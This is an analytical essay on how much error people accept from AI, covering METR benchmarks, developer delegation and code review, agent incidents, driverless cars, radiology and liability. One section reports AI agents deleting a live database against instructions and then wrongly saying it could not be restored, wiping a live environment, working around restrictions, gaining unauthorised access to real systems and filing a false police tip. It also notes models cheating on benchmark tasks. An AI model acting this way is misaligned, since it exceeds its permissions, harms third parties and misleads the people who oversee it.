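*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report on the update, also warns that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its previous set, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and relied on estimates for the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that plausible errors in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short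 by a factor of 2.3, though they hardly affect the doubling time. How METR scores cheating can matter even more. Its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

Models also do much worse when nobody can check success automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The newest models came close, and METR rated their work "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute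 expects of its employees.

The gap seems to be large inside AI companies as well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated recent models' 80% horizons on METR's scale from their scores on a general index of AI capabilities. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. At the OpenAI ratio, a model with an eight-hour horizon on the benchmark could handle real tasks of only about 15 minutes at the same reliability. The exact ratios call for some caution, because Naam is arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence and the companies measured success in their own ways. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original ones.

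### How much developers delegate

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes its figure from a securities filing, according to which Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. AI also writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

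These figures are compatible, because writing code is only part of making a change. Someone also has to decide what to build, notice when the agent has misunderstood, and judge whether the result is good enough. If an AI writes 100% of the code for a change but an engineer corrects its course three times, the engineer has delegated only part of the task. DeepMind's figure is the better guide to delegation, and it implies that about one change in eight went through without human steering.

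Coding agents also leave a record of how closely people supervise them. By default, an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code asks permission before it edits a file or runs a command, but users can let it proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

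Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to supervise differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is a sensible way to save time if they notice problems early enough. But part of the difference may be that people who dislike handing over control stop using the tool before their 750th session.

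Approving every step is a weaker check than it sounds. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, but someone who has just approved fifty in a row is unlikely to read the next one carefully. Developers may therefore lose less than they expect by turning the requests off, at least for actions that are easy to undo.

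Developers say they trust AI tools much less than their use of them suggests. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) presents the programming website's survey of more than 49,000 developers. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, while the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43% to 33%. The share who actively distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025).

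Trust in AI tools can fall while their use rises. A programmer who expects mistakes can still save time with a tool if tests will catch most of them, and people who use a tool daily see more of its errors. Waters (2026), in *Stack Overflow Survey*, describes developers as treating AI like a fast, fallible collaborator and keeping verification and debugging for themselves. Waters also notes that the survey recruited mainly through Stack Overflow's own channels, so it over-represents the site's most engaged users. The answers date from 2025 and concern much weaker models than those of late 2026.

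### What happened when one company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of a company that delegated most of its programming to AI. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, and the average active developer produced 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 before the order.

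AI may not have caused all of that increase. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and attributed a gain of about 46% to adopting and using AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and may or may not have come from AI. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest, so gains at most other firms would probably be smaller.

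Reviewers could not keep up. The company's total number of pull requests tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The company mostly closed the gap by having AI review the code:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

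Almost a third of changes therefore went through without any human review, and only about a fifth received a written comment from a reviewer. The company had set a target for output but none for errors, and nobody appears to have decided in advance that a third of changes were safe enough to leave to machines. This level of checking is a revealed threshold, inferred from what people did.

Even so, the share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, which He and colleagues treat as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the number of reverts still grows with the number of changes. If developers revert 1% of changes, a company that goes from 1,000 changes a month to 3,100 goes from 10 reverts to 31, without a matching increase in its error budget.

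Reverts also miss faults that nobody notices or traces to a particular change, and faults that developers fix with a second change instead of undoing the first. Developers often choose the second change, especially when other code already depends on the first. At this company, pull requests that fixed bugs grew 2.6-fold per developer, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired new AI-written code or cleared up old problems. They found that developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, but they could not see whether the fixes touched the same files.

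Code can also work correctly and still be hard to understand or change. The difficulty appears months later, when someone needs to modify the code, and the study ended too soon to measure much of this.

Security flaws are the most worrying gap, because a login page with a flaw still logs people in. It passes ordinary tests, and nobody complains or reverts it until an attacker finds the flaw. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 language models 80 programming tasks, each with an opportunity to introduce a known type of flaw, and 45% of the resulting code samples contained one. Veracode sells software that finds such flaws and chose tasks where they were likely, so ordinary AI-written code should have fewer. Newer models may also do better. The result still shows that a low revert rate is weak evidence that code is secure, and that a company needs separate security checks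 if people no longer read the code.

### Where tolerance ends

Developers become much stricter when an agent can reach live systems. In July 2025, Fortune reported that a Replit coding agent had deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to change anything without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it. In response, Replit separated the databases that agents use for development from those that customers depend on.

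An agent with too much access can also use up an error budget quickly. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system in December 2025. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment, which interrupted a service for some of Amazon's cloud customers for 13 hours. A 99.9% availability target allows that much downtime over 18 months. Amazon blamed the engineers' overly broad permissions rather than the AI, and began requiring a second person to review access to live systems. The agent may also have been at fault, but with narrower permissions the same mistake would have done little harm.

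Better models take destructive actions less often. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, describes coding tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, in which evaluators wrote the beginning of the model's response. Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 18 to 25% of these tests and Claude Opus 4.6 in 40 to 48%. In ordinary monitoring, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview worked around a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. That rate is very low for code that someone will test, but ten million responses could still include up to a thousand such cases, and one of them might affect someone else's computer.

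Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 and an internal research model gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further cases, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. A programmer might welcome the same persistence in an agent trying to get past a failing test.

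In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and relatively old model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had the tip marked as spam, so it seems to have done no damage. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

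Anthropic described the overall impact of the stray actions on other people's websites as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The company lets Claude write over 90% of its code, yet it accepted almost no risk of more such actions. The difference makes sense because when Claude breaks Anthropic's own code, the damage falls on Anthropic, whose engineers can catch the mistake with tests and revert it. A police department has none of Anthropic's tests or logs, never agreed to take part, and may have to investigate a tip before dismissing it.

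The suspension also has a drawback. Anthropic can test its models on copies of websites, but a copy may lack the odd login pages and broken forms that lead an agent to improvise, so the tests could miss the behaviour that prompted the suspension.

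## Whether AI should meet a stricter standard than people

Many people want AI to make fewer errors than a human in any serious job, as the medical surveys found. Weighing the expected harm supports that demand only if an AI's error does more harm than a person's. Otherwise, an institution that waits for AI to make fewer errors than people allows avoidable human errors in the meantime.

### What waiting costs

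In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated the cost of waiting for safer driverless cars. They compared a policy of letting consumers buy the cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with policies of waiting for 75% or 90%. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures they examined:

| | Sell at 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
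|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Deaths prevented by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the first future, the cars keep improving and are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. The early policy saves more lives over the long term in all 500 futures.

That advantage comes mainly from good cars becoming common sooner, and very little of it comes from the years when the cars are only slightly better than people. Suppose 37,000 people would die on US roads every year without the cars, about the 2016 figure, and that the cars' safety and share of traffic rise at constant rates. The early policy then prevents about 790,000 deaths by 2070 and the late one about 413,000, nearly the same ratio as in RAND's model. Only about 58,000 of those 790,000 deaths are prevented before 2035.

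The result therefore depends on how long the wait is. RAND's example assumes that people would adopt nearly perfect cars faster, in 30 years instead of 40. In the simplified version, a delay of just under six years would cause no extra deaths by 2070. Kalra and Groves expected a longer delay because the cars learn from the miles they drive, and small test fleets drive few miles. But Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, acknowledge that their model does not predict how fast the cars will improve or spread, and that its users supply those figures. Waymo has since cut injury crashes by 82% with a few thousand taxis, which suggests that cars can improve a lot without mass sales, though they still need to drive on public roads.

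The model also leaves out hacking, according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*. Kalra herself warned that a backlash against a single crash could halt the industry, and thought the right standard probably lay between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her spouse ran a company developing driverless vehicles at the time, and said he had no influence on the report.

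China has since had a backlash of this kind. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis froze at once in Wuhan, trapping passengers for up to two hours. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Beijing suspended new permits nationwide a few weeks later, so companies could not add cars or enter new cities. Permits resumed by July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). In October, Xpeng announced a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou (*China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng*, China Economic Review, 2026). The pause lasted months, far less than the 20-year wait in RAND's example.

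### Reasons patients give

For *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (2024), Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues interviewed 16 women at a Stockholm hospital where an AI was reading mammograms alongside radiologists. The women would forgive a radiologist for missing a cancer much more readily than an AI. They reasoned that people make mistakes, but technology in health care should work, and they saw little point in introducing it otherwise. Two women added that an AI's mistakes would be systematic and could be catastrophic, whereas a radiologist who missed a few cancers in a day would do limited harm. A few thought that neither AI nor radiologists could be right every time.

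Human fallibility is a reason to blame a radiologist less for an error, but not to prefer the radiologist's errors to an AI's, because a missed tumour grows just as fast in either case. The worry about systematic mistakes is different because it concerns how much harm the errors do.

The women did not expect AI to be perfect. Many would accept it if it found more cancers than radiologists do, and all would accept it as long as one radiologist took part in the first reading. Only 16 of the 63 women invited agreed to an interview, and most of those 16 had high trust in the health service, so the study is better evidence of what reasons people have than of how common each reason is. Women outside Sweden have set similar conditions. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) reviews 44 studies, including one in which 50 Australian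 women broadly accepted AI in breast screening if people stayed involved and the AI performed well.

### Errors that happen together

Two systems with the same average error rate can have very different worst days. Suppose radiologists read 10,000 scans a day and independently misread 1% of them. An AI reading the same scans misreads 0.5% on 99 days out of 100 and 50.5% on the remaining day, perhaps after a faulty update.

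| Errors per day | Radiologists | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 100 | 100 |
| Typical day | 100 | 50 |
| Worst day in 100 | about 124 | 5,050 |

A hospital that tried the AI for 30 days would have a 74% chance of never seeing the bad day, in which case it would conclude that the AI was twice as good as its radiologists.

If each error harms one patient and has no other effect, the AI and the radiologists do equal harm over the year. The AI does more harm if it makes so many errors in one day that they overwhelm the safeguards that normally limit the damage, such as the staff who call patients back after someone spots a mistake.

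A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 overwhelmed one of Waymo's safeguards and showed that a fleet can fail without any car making a wrong decision. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that these requests had worked in smaller outages. With nearly a third of the city dark, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dead signals successfully, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the replies came late and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The head of the city's emergency department later complained that emergency workers had to move the cars themselves.

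Shared faults are also easier to repair than scattered ones. Waymo responded to the power cut by updating its whole fleet, which nobody can do for a city's human drivers. But repairs don't always work. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes again after the June recall.

A lower average error rate would not necessarily prevent large-scale failures. The engineer Philip Koopman and the robotics researcher Missy Cummings want robotaxi companies to have to get additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size, to show that they can handle such failures (reported in LexisNexis, 2025). This would limit fleet size without changing the permitted crash rate.

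Using several models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one multiple-choice test, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. This overlap was greater among more accurate models.

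Copies of a single model have even more similar errors. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, the group is equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A firm that has one AI check another should therefore expect less protection than from two independent reviewers.

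Some of this overlap may arise only because some questions are hard for both models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models that succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than their accuracy alone would predict, even if nothing else connects them. Human experts also struggle with hard cases, and may have learned the same mistaken rule from the same textbook. A fair comparison would also need to measure the correlation between people's errors.

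### More cases, more errors

An AI that makes mistakes less often than people can still do more harm in total if it makes the work so cheap that there is more of it. Naito imagines a review agency that receives three times as many applications and halves its error rate. If it used to approve 20 harmful products among 1,000 applications, it now approves 30 among 3,000. To keep the total at 20, it would have to cut its error rate to a third of the original.

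Naito notes that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. The office would have to cut its error rate by 63% to make no more mistakes on December's applications than on November's.

The calculation leaves out the value of the additional cases. Naito's agency also decides 2,970 applications correctly instead of 980, and if enough of them are for useful products, ten more mistakes may be acceptable. Similarly, a patient who would otherwise go without treatment should compare an AI's errors with the harm of going untreated. In driving, the improvement may be too large for increased volume to cancel out. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, traffic would have to grow more than fivefold before injuries rose.

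Naito applies the argument only to places where anyone can submit as much as they like, such as patent offices and academic journals. A hospital's caseload depends on how many patients it has, so a better AI there should mean fewer errors in total. Where volume is the problem, Naito proposes capping it. The preprint server arXiv did this in October 2026, limiting each submitter to two papers a month. But a cap on each person may not be enough if the number of submitters keeps growing.

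### Uneven errors and untested conditions

An AI can also be more accurate than people on average but less accurate for a particular group. Suppose radiologists misread 2% of scans for every kind of patient, while an AI misreads 0.6% for most patients but 8.6% for the 5% who have an unusual condition. Among 10,000 patients, the AI makes 100 errors and the radiologists 200, but errors in the smaller group rise from 10 to 43 with the AI. Some of the Swedish women worried that AI would be less accurate for women with breast implants or dense tissue.

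A stricter limit on the average would not necessarily protect that group, because the developer could meet a 0.5% limit by improving the AI only for the majority. The hospital would do better to send the smaller group's scans to radiologists, which would leave 57 errors in the majority and 10 in the smaller group. The total of 67 is fewer than either the AI or the radiologists would make alone. To do this, the hospital has to measure the AI's and the radiologists' error rates for each group and identify which patients belong to the smaller one.

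When many institutions use similar models, the same person may also be rejected by all of them. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview (0.75^20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The 20% is not an error rate, because many of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and human recruiters would also agree to reject some of them.

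A better reason to demand more than human accuracy is that an AI may do worse in use than in tests. If a hospital thinks the error rate could triple in use, it can require a test error rate one third of the human rate, so that the AI would still match people. Koopman's standard of ten times safer than the average driver has the same purpose. A margin offers little protection against conditions that nobody tested, such as a citywide power cut, so the hospital also has to record errors in use. As that evidence accumulates, the hospital can reduce the margin.

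### How liability moves the threshold

When an AI contributes to an injury, it may be unclear who is responsible. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* lists clinicians, developers, manufacturers and health care organisations as candidates, and adds that opaque systems make the cause of an error hard to establish. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

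Someone harmed by an error needs compensation even if such errors are rare, so a lower error rate does not solve this problem. A law or contract can settle who pays, as Nolla's agreement with Utah partly does. But how courts assign blame also changes which errors doctors are willing to risk.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in *NEJM AI*, in which more than 1,300 people acted as mock jurors. They blamed a radiologist more for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, warned that this could leave radiologists worse off than if they had missed it without AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were more lenient if the radiologist and the AI had agreed, or if the jurors learned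 how often the AI was wrong.

The same team then gave 282 people a case in which an AI correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist overruled it. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result, 53% did. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so participants were responding to the difference in procedure.

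An AI's support can also protect a doctor whose decision turned out badly. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and harmed the patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany with a case about a chemotherapy dose. The 1,202 Americans rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7:

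| Dose the doctor gave | AI recommended it | AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For either dose, the AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Average ratings from German physicians and German laypeople were also higher with the AI's support. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability need not discourage doctors from using AI. Liability may still discourage doctors from going against the AI's advice.

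This pressure can move a doctor's threshold away from the one that minimises harm. Suppose an AI flags a scan that looks normal to the radiologist. If a follow-up test costs the patient and the hospital $1,000, and a missed abnormality does $100,000 worth of harm, the test is worthwhile when the chance of an abnormality is above 1%. But the radiologist loses only $20 worth of time by ordering the test and expects a miss to cost $10,000 in legal trouble, so the radiologist's own threshold is 0.2%. If overruling an AI doubles the legal cost, that threshold falls to 0.1%. At that level, radiologists order 1,000 tests, costing $1 million, to prevent one $100,000 injury. They tolerate far more false alarms from the AI than is good for patients. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary tests.

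Liability can also keep out an AI that makes fewer errors than people. Suppose a clinic's doctors make 20 serious errors a year and 5 of them lead to compensation. An AI would make 10, but 8 would lead to compensation because the software keeps a record of every decision. If each payment is the same size, the clinic saves money by keeping its doctors, although patients suffer twice as many errors. If the same share of the AI's errors led to compensation, the clinic would switch only to an AI that made at most 6, less than a third of the doctors' total.

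Courts could reduce these distortions by telling jurors how often the AI is wrong, since ignoring an alarm is weaker evidence of carelessness when most alarms are false. Hospitals could have radiologists read each scan before they see the AI's result, but the extra reading would use up some of the time the AI saves. If the clinic had to pay the same amount for the same injury, and equally reliably, whether a doctor or an AI caused it, it would have a financial reason to choose whichever does less harm.
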